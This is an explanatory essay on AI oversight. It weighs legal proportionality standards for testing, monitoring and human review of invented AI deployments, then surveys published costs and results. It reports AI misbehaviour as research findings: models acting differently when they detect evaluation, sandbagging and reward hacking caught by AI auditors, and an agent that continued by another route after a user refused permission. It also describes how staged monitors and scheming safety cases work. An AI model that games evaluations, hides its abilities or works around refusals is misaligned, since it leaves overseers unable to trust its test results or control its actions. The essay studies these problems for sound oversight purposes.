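In a lawsuit, an opponent asks for evidence and a judge decides whether to order its release. AI companies often face no such opponent or judge. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. On 4 December White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the redacted material could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking to see the report in confidence by 11 December. An American judge could settle a dispute like this by ordering the company to show the report to the other side's lawyers and forbidding them to share it.

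Companies can also decline to be tested. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a British government institute that tests AI for safety. Later that month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent testing.

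The lack of a judge is a real weakness of the analogy, but people can create something like one. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee. That committee is part of the organisation under review, so a regulator with the power to order tests would be more independent. The company in deployment B can use a simpler arrangement, in which its security team proposes tests and an executive who is not responsible for the launch date decides which ones to run.

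A lawsuit also has a rough upper limit on what each side can lose. Laura Zubulake estimated her damages at up to $13 million, so the judge could compare the cost of any search with that figure. The $5 million in deployment B is only a guess, and if the agent deleted the backups as well, the company might not survive. The company can limit its loss by keeping the backups where the agent can't reach them, but the provider of C has no remedy that simple. For C, comparing cost with the amount at stake could justify almost any expense, or almost none if someone first multiplies that amount by a tiny, guessed probability.

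Oversight is more valuable than discovery in one way, because it tries to prevent future events rather than gather evidence about past ones. A test can stop an accident, while an old e-mail can only help to compensate someone for it. But test results are less reliable than documents. Searching a backup tape doesn't change the e-mails on it, whereas Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that models can behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Results also go out of date when a company changes the model or gives it new tools. The EU's code therefore requires providers to reassess a model when its risks change materially, and to review their whole safety framework at least once a year.

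Finally, the people at risk from an AI system usually have no part in decisions about its oversight. Zubulake had a lawyer to explain why the tapes mattered, but the customers of the company in B may not know that the agent exists, and a company can easily overlook losses that fall on other people. In discovery, the first factor partly remedies this by letting judges consider interests beyond those of the two parties. The EU's code encourages providers to consult civil society and other affected groups, but consultation doesn't entitle anyone to demand a test, so a regulator has to demand one for them.

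### Who should have to prove what

In discovery, each side has to supply the information it is best placed to know. The responder usually explains the cost, and the requester explains the benefit. The Bolch Judicial Institute adds that responders can't refuse with a stock objection. The judge then decides what is objectively reasonable, so a party's sincere belief that a search is pointless isn't enough.

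In AI oversight, the same principle puts most of the burden on the provider or deployer, which knows what a test would cost and knows far more than anyone else about what it might find. A regulator who asks for a test should have to describe a plausible way for the system to cause harm and explain how the test would detect it. A company that wants to refuse should have to give cost figures. A judge rejected the $500,000 estimate from the maker of medical products because it lacked detail, and a bare claim that a safety test is too expensive should be rejected for the same reason.

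The EU's code goes further and makes providers justify the release itself. Before a model goes on the market, its provider must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. A provider that searches for qualified outside evaluators and finds none can still release the model, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that developers make claims about safety and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.

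But there may be no good way to check such a claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on a safety test only because training taught it to do well on that test. If regulators demanded conclusive proof anyway, they would have to either block every advanced model or accept proof they knew was weak. Cotra wants companies to make their evidence transparent, which would help researchers develop proper standards.

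The difficulty is smaller if the duty to produce evidence is separate from the question of who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A company can always hand over its test results, accident records and cost estimates, even when they don't settle the matter. If it withholds any of this evidence, it shouldn't be able to rely on what it withheld to avoid a safeguard.

When doubt remains, which side should lose depends on what each is asking for. If the company in B wants its agent to delete live data without approval, and the trial doesn't show whether that is safe, the company should have to keep the approval step. Keeping it is a small burden, and the company would profit from removing it. But if an engineer wants a person to check all 2,000 of the agent's daily actions, which would take more than 33 hours of review a day, the engineer should have to explain what this would catch that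 checking only the deletions would miss.

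## Four standards for how much is enough

The six factors list what to weigh, but they don't settle how heavy a burden is too heavy. Law and safety regulation offer at least four answers. Under cost-benefit balancing, a company pays for a measure if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Under the British rule of gross disproportion, the company pays unless the cost far exceeds the benefit. A stricter standard requires every technically feasible measure, whatever the price. EU law uses a three-step test to limit what authorities can impose.

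These standards can lead to different decisions about Deployment B. Suppose the company is considering two measures, again with invented figures. For $80,000 a year, it could have staff monitor the coding agent and stop it when something looks wrong. For $20,000 a year, it could run a restricted test environment, where the agent tries each change on a copy of the database before the change reaches the live systems. Either measure alone would halve the yearly chance of the $5 million accident, from 1% to 0.5%, and cut the expected yearly loss from $50,000 to $25,000. Adding the second measure would halve the remaining risk and save another $12,500.

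### Cost-benefit balancing

The best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), an American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the loss it would cause (L):

B < P × L

Taken literally, the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, which gives wrong answers when the precaution removes only part of the risk. A measure that cost $40,000 and saved $10,000 would pass in deployment B, because $40,000 is less than $50,000. Economists therefore use a marginal form, which compares what a measure adds to the burden with what it takes off the expected loss:

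extra burden < reduction in (P × L)

A company that follows this rule keeps spending on oversight until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. Stopping there minimizes the sum of the burden and the remaining expected loss.

The test environment passes because it costs $20,000 and saves $25,000, while monitoring fails because it costs $80,000 and saves the same amount. If the company already has the test environment, monitoring fails by a wider margin because it then saves only $12,500.

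Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain that courts in negligence cases also consider how a precaution affects the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many accidents but defeat the purpose of driving. They add that judges seldom have precise probabilities or values, so judges rarely do the algebra and mostly try to avoid an obvious disproportion in either direction.

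One problem with cost-benefit balancing is that the company usually does the calculation and has an interest in the result. A manager in B who doesn't want the test environment can justify skipping it by estimating the yearly chance of an accident at 0.7% instead of 1%. On that estimate, the environment saves $17,500, which is less than it costs, and it could take decades of accident records to prove the manager wrong. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that choose how to measure their own risks get their systems placed in a lower category than they should be.

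Defenders can reply that a written calculation at least lets an auditor challenge the 0.7%. The formula also counts everybody's losses, so a company that leaves out its customers' losses has applied it wrongly. But neither point helps with harms such as discrimination, which have no agreed price.

### Gross disproportion

The British standard goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a man who died when an underground roadway collapsed on him. The law required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such road. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner could escape liability only by proving that securing the road was not "reasonably practicable". According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive.

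Lord Justice Asquith's test weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. To escape liability, the owner had to show a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Regulators now call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the British safety regulator's views, turns this into a ratio. A company can refuse a measure if

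cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has no formula for the factor and judges case by case. The greater the risk, the larger the factor can be. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures it gave to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

HSE uses these factors for deaths and injuries, so applying them to a company's database is a loose analogy. Monitoring in deployment B saves $25,000 and costs 3.2 times that. The company would have to pay up to $50,000 at a factor of 2 and up to $75,000 at a factor of 3, so it could refuse monitoring in both cases. At a factor of 10, the limit would be $250,000 and the company would have to pay. It would still have to pay if it already had the test environment, because ten times the extra $12,500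 saved is $125,000, which is more than monitoring costs.

At a factor of 3, small changes reverse the answer. If the yearly chance of an accident were 1.1% instead of 1%, monitoring would save $27,500 and the company would have to pay up to $82,500 for it. HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions like this, particularly when they use a calculation to justify refusing a measure. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* says a company also has to subtract any savings it makes from the cost. If the monitoring staff saved the engineers $10,000 a year by spotting ordinary bugs, the net cost would be $70,000, or 2.8 times the benefit, and the company would have to pay.

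HSE doesn't let companies use such calculations to justify doing less than established good practice. If giving coding agents a test environment were already good practice, the company in B couldn't use a calculation to avoid building one.

British judges and officials have criticised the gross disproportion test. In a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about workers' hearing loss, Lord Mance called the test an "unjustified gloss" on a law that requires only what is reasonably practicable, the safety magazine SHP reports. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* adds that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim and predates the main British safety statute of 1974. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing the test with a test of what is "proportionate". Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, welcomes the proposal, which closely follows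 wording that Nail's own law firm had submitted.

The practical complaint is that nobody knows where "gross" begins. Nuclear companies have told the government that it can be hard to show they have met ALARP, and the UK government's *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry* accepts that this uncertainty can add cost and delay. A high factor can also waste money that would do more good elsewhere. If the company in B had four similar agents, the $80,000 for monitoring one would pay for test environments for all four, and save $100,000 instead of $25,000.

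Fraser and Bello y Villarino nevertheless prefer ALARP for AI, because they think uncertainty should count in favour of caution. They also like that the disproportion factor can rise with the risk, since some of AI's possible harms are very unlikely but very grave. So the factor is partly a margin for error. At a factor of 3, the company in B still does enough if monitoring turns out to be worth up to three times its estimate. But if the company used pessimistic estimates, applying the factor counts the same caution twice.

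### As far as technically feasible

Under this standard, a company must take every risk-reducing measure that existing technology allows, regardless of cost.

The company in B would have to pay $100,000 a year for both monitoring and the test environment to save $37,500. It would then have to add more oversight, such as hiring people to check each of the agent's 2,000 daily actions and a second team to check the first, because each step would probably catch something.

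The standard is absurd if taken to its limit, because it is always feasible to switch the agent off. Anyone who applies it has to assume that the system will go on doing its job. International guidance on medical devices makes this explicit with the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. A manufacturer could reduce the danger by lowering the power until the unit no longer worked, but the guidance doesn't require that.

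The standard does have the advantage of not needing an estimate of probability. This helps when nobody has a good one, and it means the manager who prefers an estimate of 0.7% to one of 1% gains nothing by choosing the lower figure. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also accept that strict wording could discourage companies from resolving every doubt in the way that saves them money.

### The three-step test in EU law

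The EU's treaties forbid it to do more than it needs to in order to achieve its aims, and *Truly risk based regulation of artificial intelligence* notes that the AI Act refers to this principle. Mougan and colleagues set out the three conditions that an EU measure has to meet:

- It is suitable if it consistently serves a legitimate aim and reaches a minimum level of effectiveness.
- It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would be equally effective.
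- It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

The test limits authorities and doesn't itself oblige companies to do anything. Suppose a regulator uses its powers to order the company in B to monitor its agent. Monitoring is suitable, since it halves the risk. But it isn't necessary, since the test environment does the same at a quarter of the cost. The regulator can't require monitoring, though it could order the company to build the test environment.

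The answer depends on how much protection the regulator wants. If it decides that halving the risk isn't enough, it could ask for both measures, which together save $37,500. The test environment can't save that much alone, so monitoring might now be necessary. The regulator would then have to defend the balance between spending an extra $80,000 a year and saving an extra $12,500.

Necessity is also sensitive to small differences, because two measures are almost never exactly equal. If the test environment saved $24,000 instead of $25,000, it would no longer be as effective as monitoring, and monitoring would pass as necessary. Mougan and colleagues would treat a negligible difference as no difference, but they accept that someone has to judge what is negligible. The marginal form of Hand's formula helps here, because monitoring would cost $60,000 more than the test environment to save $1,000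 more, which is clearly unbalanced.

### Why the standards disagree

| Standard (invented figures for deployment B) | Monitoring: costs $80,000, saves $25,000 | Test environment: costs $20,000, saves $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit balancing | The company can refuse | The company must pay |
| Gross disproportion | The company can refuse at a factor of 2 or 3 but must pay at 10 | The company must pay |
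| Technical feasibility | The company must pay | The company must pay |
| EU three-step test | The regulator can't insist, because the test environment does as much for less | The regulator can insist |

The standards differ largely in how many dollars of burden a company should accept to prevent one dollar of expected harm. The limit is one dollar under cost-benefit balancing and between two and ten under gross disproportion, on HSE's rules of thumb. Technical feasibility has no limit. The EU's test doesn't set a number, since a burden can outweigh a benefit without "clearly" outweighing it, but it adds a comparison with the alternatives. Monitoring therefore fails both cost-benefit balancing and the EU's test, but for different reasons. If the test environment didn't exist, monitoring would still fail cost-benefit balancing, but whether it failed the EU's test would depend on whether 3.2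 to 1 is a clear imbalance.

All four standards favour the test environment. The company and its regulator should therefore look for cheaper ways to achieve safety before they argue about how heavily to weigh it.

### How Article 9 got its wording

The drafting of Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management for high-risk systems, was partly a dispute over which of these standards to use. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament then proposed their own versions. Fraser and Bello y Villarino compared all three versions while the institutions were still negotiating.

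| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that providers must identify | Known and foreseeable | Those "most likely to occur" | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| How far to reduce risks by design | "As far as possible" | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
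| Residual risk | Judged acceptable | Judged acceptable | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| Limits on the burden | None | Only risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce; an "appropriate balance" between requirements | "Appropriate and targeted" measures, weighed against the system's benefits | The Council's two limits, and "appropriate and targeted" measures |

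The negotiators dropped the Council's phrase "most likely to occur", which would have excluded rare harms, however severe. They also dropped Parliament's idea of weighing measures against a system's benefits.

The resulting text doesn't clearly follow any one standard. The words "technically feasible" suggest that cost is irrelevant, but in the European Commission's current text, the whole article covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information, so cost could still affect which risks count. The feasibility test also applies only to design and development, while for risks that remain, providers must add control measures "where appropriate". If an agent like the one in B counted as high-risk, its provider might have to build in a test environment because it is feasible, but monitoring by staff could be required only "where appropriate".

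Gasiola and colleagues read the whole Act as a balancing exercise. They argue that lawmakers first weighed the harm a system could do against its purpose, then weighed the benefits of regulating it against the burden on companies and authorities. They point out that the Act bans AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work but allows them for medical or security reasons, even though the systems are just as intrusive in those cases. This is good evidence of how lawmakers sorted AI systems into categories, but weaker evidence of how much a provider has to spend under Article 9. Gasiola and colleagues also note that the Commission has published no method for calculating risk.

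### What happened when medical device makers had to ignore cost

Fraser and Bello y Villarino's case against "as far as possible" rests on the history of medical device regulation. The EU's rules for these devices use the same phrase but define it as reducing risk without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission's draft of the AI Act copied much of the wording but left out the definition.

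The Commission had already objected in 2010 to the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, because the standard treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP and let manufacturers consider cost. A revised European version stated that manufacturers had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

The organisations that certify devices then reported that manufacturers didn't know "where to stop reducing risk". A trade magazine advised companies that wanted to consider the economic impact of a risk to "create a separate document for that purpose". Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that when cost reasoning is banned, companies still decide what they can afford, but regulators and patients never see the calculation.

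The argument is plausible, though one magazine's advice doesn't show how many manufacturers kept separate files. Some may just have wanted to keep business risks out of a safety report. Still, every manufacturer stopped somewhere, and if the safety file couldn't mention money, it can't have included the full reason.

In practice, certifiers came to accept the "state of the art" as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this works badly for AI because the leading companies largely set the state of the art themselves. In January 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. A standard that seems to apply regardless of cost could therefore loosen whenever competition increases.

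Some of this criticism also applies to the final Article 9. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought "as far as technically feasible" was workable only alongside Parliament's other references to reasonableness, and the negotiators kept only some of those. The article still doesn't clearly allow a provider to cite price as its reason for not taking a feasible measure.

### Applying the three steps to tests of AI models

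Mougan and colleagues' 2026 paper in *Science* applies the EU's test to the narrower question of when a regulator can require the provider of an advanced general-purpose model to run a particular evaluation. The paper grew out of workshops held by the AI Office, but it doesn't commit the Office to anything, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

A suitable evaluation has to provide enough information about a specific risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria: the evaluation should be realistic, specific to the risk, rigorous as a measurement, and sensitive enough to detect changes in what a model can do. The last criterion rules out a test that every model passes or every model fails.

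For necessity and balance, they plot an evaluation's effectiveness, meaning how much it reveals about the risk, against its burden. Each type of evaluation is a curve, and each point on the curve is one version of it. A version with more test questions or better tools for the model usually reveals more but is more burdensome. An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation reveals at least as much with less burden. The evaluations that meet this condition form what economists call a Pareto frontier.

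Suppose the provider of deployment C can choose between a quick test for $5,000, a realistic test for $40,000, and a much longer version of the quick test for $60,000 that reveals no more than the realistic one. (These figures are invented.) The long version is off the frontier, so a regulator shouldn't require it. The other two are on the frontier, and choosing between them is a matter of balance that depends on how dangerous the model seems, how confident the provider is of that, and how large the provider is. As in legal discovery, a provider gets less sympathy for burdens it created itself.

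Their example is the attack on widely available software that could start a disaster in deployment C. They compare three existing tests of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in code:

| Test | What it reveals | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The model gets the specific code that contains a planted flaw. Failure is informative, but success is only weak evidence of danger. | Low |
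| BountyBench | The model works under conditions closer to those of human experts, on a wider range of tasks, so testers can see where it fails. | Higher, because testers must set up and run several systems |
| CyberGym | The model faces a larger and more varied set of flaws in highly realistic conditions, which gives stronger statistical evidence. | Apparently the highest |

Each of the three has versions that provide information the other two couldn't provide as easily. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require BountyBench or CyberGym only if there are signs of higher risk. A model that clearly can't exploit a flaw when given the faulty code is unlikely to succeed against a real target.

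The example ranks the tests by description, without measuring their burden or how much information they provide, so a regulator couldn't yet draw the curves for a real model. A regulator may never be able to draw a single set, because one test can reveal more about how well a model finds flaws while another reveals more about how well it exploits them. Mougan and colleagues accept that no single score captures both. They want researchers who develop evaluations to publish the burden and effectiveness of each one alongside those of its rivals, which would at least allow rough comparisons.

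The graph also leaves out whether the results could change the provider's decision. A regulator that requires an evaluation should therefore say in advance which results would delay the release or lead to new safeguards.

Starting with cheap tests saves money only if the model is weak enough to fail them. If a dangerous model fails HonestCyberEval because the testers set it up badly, or because the model detects the test and underperforms, the provider may never run the tests that would have exposed the danger. Mougan and colleagues allow for this by requiring the failure to be convincing and unambiguous. They also cite the EU's precautionary principle, which gives considerable weight to testing until evaluators are adequately confident in their risk estimate. This brings the EU's standard somewhat closer to gross disproportion, since a regulator could justify another expensive round of testing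 by arguing that the size of the risk is still unknown.

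## What testing, monitoring and human review cost and what they find

Most of these standards compare a measure's cost with the harm it prevents. The figures for deployment B were invented, but researchers and AI companies have begun to publish some real ones.

### Dividing a budget

Each kind of oversight brings smaller returns as a company buys more of it. The first tests of the coding agent in B would cover obvious dangers such as deleting data, and later tests would cover increasingly unlikely ones. Suppose the company can buy oversight in blocks of $5,000 a year. The table gives the expected loss each block would prevent.

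| Invented figures for deployment B | First $5,000 | Second $5,000 | Third $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing each update before release | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Software that monitors the agent's logs | $9,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Human review of risky actions | $7,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |

With $20,000, the company should buy two blocks of testing and one each of monitoring and review, which together prevent $34,000 of expected loss. If it split the money equally between testing and review, it would prevent only $28,000.

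The rule is to spend each extra dollar where it prevents the most expected loss. When a company can adjust its spending smoothly, it ends up with the same return everywhere:

risk reduction per extra dollar of testing = risk reduction per extra dollar of monitoring = risk reduction per extra dollar of human review

If the returns differed, the company could move a dollar from the least productive measure to the most productive one and become safer at no extra cost.

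The size of the budget still depends on the legal standard. Under cost-benefit balancing, the company would stop spending at $20,000, because the next-best block costs $5,000 and prevents only $4,000 of loss. Under gross disproportion with a factor of 2, it would also have to buy the second blocks of monitoring and review.

Testing, monitoring and human review overlap. Once testing has found a fault and engineers have fixed it, a reviewer can't also catch it, so each time the company buys one measure, it needs to re-estimate the figures for the others.

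### Testing

A test failure shows engineers what to fix, but it is harder to know what to conclude when a system passes every test.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of tasks, and testers run n independent trials. The system passes any one trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability

(1 − p)^n

The testers want to know how high p could be before a clean record becomes surprising. By convention, they choose the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. They set the expression equal to 0.05 and take the natural logarithm of both sides:

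n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 such trials, that limit is about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, at least 95% of such test series would include a failure. If the testers see one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and they need around 47,000 trials to make the same claim.

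The benefits office in deployment A could use the rule to put an upper limit on its unknown error rate. If staff recheck 300 randomly chosen closures and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the model wrongly closes fewer than 3,000 claims a year, costing claimants less than $1.2 million. If they recheck 3,000 and find none, the limits fall to 300 claims and $120,000. At an invented $100 per recheck, the first 300 cost $30,000 and the next 2,700 cost $270,000. Rechecking 30,000 would cost another $2.7 million and could lower the limit on claimants' losses by only $108,000.

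The accident in deployment B is too rare for this method. A 1% chance per year, at 730,000 actions a year, is one accident in 73 million actions. To rule out a higher rate, the company would need about 219 million clean trials, which is 300 years of the agent's normal work. It would need far fewer if it tested only dangerous situations. If the agent can cause the accident only when it deletes data, and one action in 10,000 is a deletion, about 22,000 realistic trials of deletions would be enough. But this works only if the testers have thought of every situation that could cause the accident.

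The rule of three also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If there had been no failures, the rule would have put the failure rate below about 1 in 18,000 tasks. But the news site Transformer reports that references to being evaluated appeared much more often in Astra's written reasoning than in Sol's, and OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

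Suppose a model behaves well in all 30,000 tests, but it recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 3,000 are evidence of how it acts when it doesn't think it is being tested, so the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, a clean record sets no limit. Testers can't simply correct for this, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

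Some failures appear only in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited use inside the company, failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from what it had learned and began monitoring whole runs.

Outsiders can also find problems without running any trials. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of one person's time in total. With this little work, they found a gap that thousands more trials might have missed. DeepMind had not defined severe harm,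 and had assumed without much evidence that people under ordinary oversight can't cause it. As a counterexample, the reviewers cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 without anyone hiding anything.

### Monitoring

The cheapest way to monitor a system is to read a random sample of its logs. A reviewer who reads 5% of the logs has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 bad actions, but will probably miss a bad action that happens only once.

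To monitor all of a model's activity, companies use classifiers, programs that separate suspicious activity from harmless. Having a powerful model study every log would be expensive, so OpenAI works in stages. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), simple classifiers inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

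OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors, though the share varies a lot between workloads. If the agent in B used $40,000 of computing a year, another invented figure, similar monitoring would add $8,000. That is a tenth of the $80,000 the company would pay staff to watch the agent, but it doesn't include staff time for handling alerts. Oversight can also delay work. In summer 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security and extended its monitoring.

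OpenAI decides what to monitor largely by how capable the model is. In August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all other use of Astra with tools. By October, it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

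Full coverage makes sense for these models because a single run can do serious damage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and a small sample would probably miss that run. An outsider can also check compliance with a fixed threshold more easily than with an instruction to monitor "proportionately", although someone still has to judge how capable each new model is.

False alarms can cost more than the computing used for monitoring. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had AI models audit records of other AI agents at work. METR's staff had already labelled the records by hand. With false alarms allowed on 5% of the harmless records, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides its abilities. Most of the sandbagging examples came from agents that researchers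 had told to sabotage a task, so the auditors might do worse when an agent sandbags unprompted.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 records contain misbehaviour and an auditor catches 80% of it. The auditor correctly flags 16 records and wrongly flags 499. At ten minutes per flag, staff spend about 86 hours to find 16 real problems. The main attraction of monitoring in stages is that a second, more expensive automated check can reduce this work. If that check cleared 90% of the false alarms and lost only one of the real cases, staff would have about 65 flags left, 15 of them real.

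Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough when it is vital to catch nearly every case. Setting an auditor to catch more cases also produces more false alarms for people to sort through.

Investigating an incident can also be expensive. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services to analyse about 1,300 records, some of them millions of tokens long. METR warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable, and that one of them would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

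### Human review

Ben Green's influential 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies give governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it was suitable and that the planned oversight worked.

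Much of the trouble with human review comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when there is good reason to doubt it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues reported an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice and averaged about 85%. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases, and the average was about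 73%. Real systems are usually wrong much less often than that, but rare errors might be even harder to notice.

Approval fatigue develops as people who answer many similar requests stop reading them carefully. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who regularly review code written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The proposed changes had not become smaller, and reviewers had not become more lenient towards code written by people.

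Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code had improved, and the four main agents all received updates that year. The comparison with human code can't rule out such an improvement either. A better argument for habituation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approvals while the calendar date hardly did, although each reviewer's experience also grows over time. To settle this, researchers would need to plant known faults in the code and count how many the reviewers catch.

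In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't necessarily mean that users were careless. But some of the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted to clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. One of them refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the user couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

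Many people give up on approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in one session. In 31 cases, the request didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any commands. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people don't report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

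Even attentive reviewers may disagree about what counts as a failure. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 test results from an AI application and agreed on 83.3% of them. But they would have agreed on about 74% by chance, because the same verdict made up most of each person's judgments. The study's measure of agreement beyond chance was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

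Reviewers also need something to check the output against. Li and colleagues describe a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error became known only after a university researcher alerted the media. The only way to find it was to look up the judgment, so if a company budgets only for reading the output, its reviewers will miss errors like this.

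### When more review makes outcomes worse

A tired reviewer might catch fewer dangerous actions when there are more actions to check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the safest policy for a coding agent is therefore to send a person fewer than all of its actions. The number caught is

dangerous actions caught = dangerous actions reviewed × share that the reviewer notices

Suppose that 10 of an agent's 2,000 actions are dangerous. Software picks out the 100 that look riskiest, including 8 of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who reads only those 100 notices 90% of the dangerous actions among them, and so catches about 7. If the company sends the reviewer all 2,000 instead, the reviewer rushes and notices only 40% of the 10 dangerous actions, catching 4 after reading twenty times as much.

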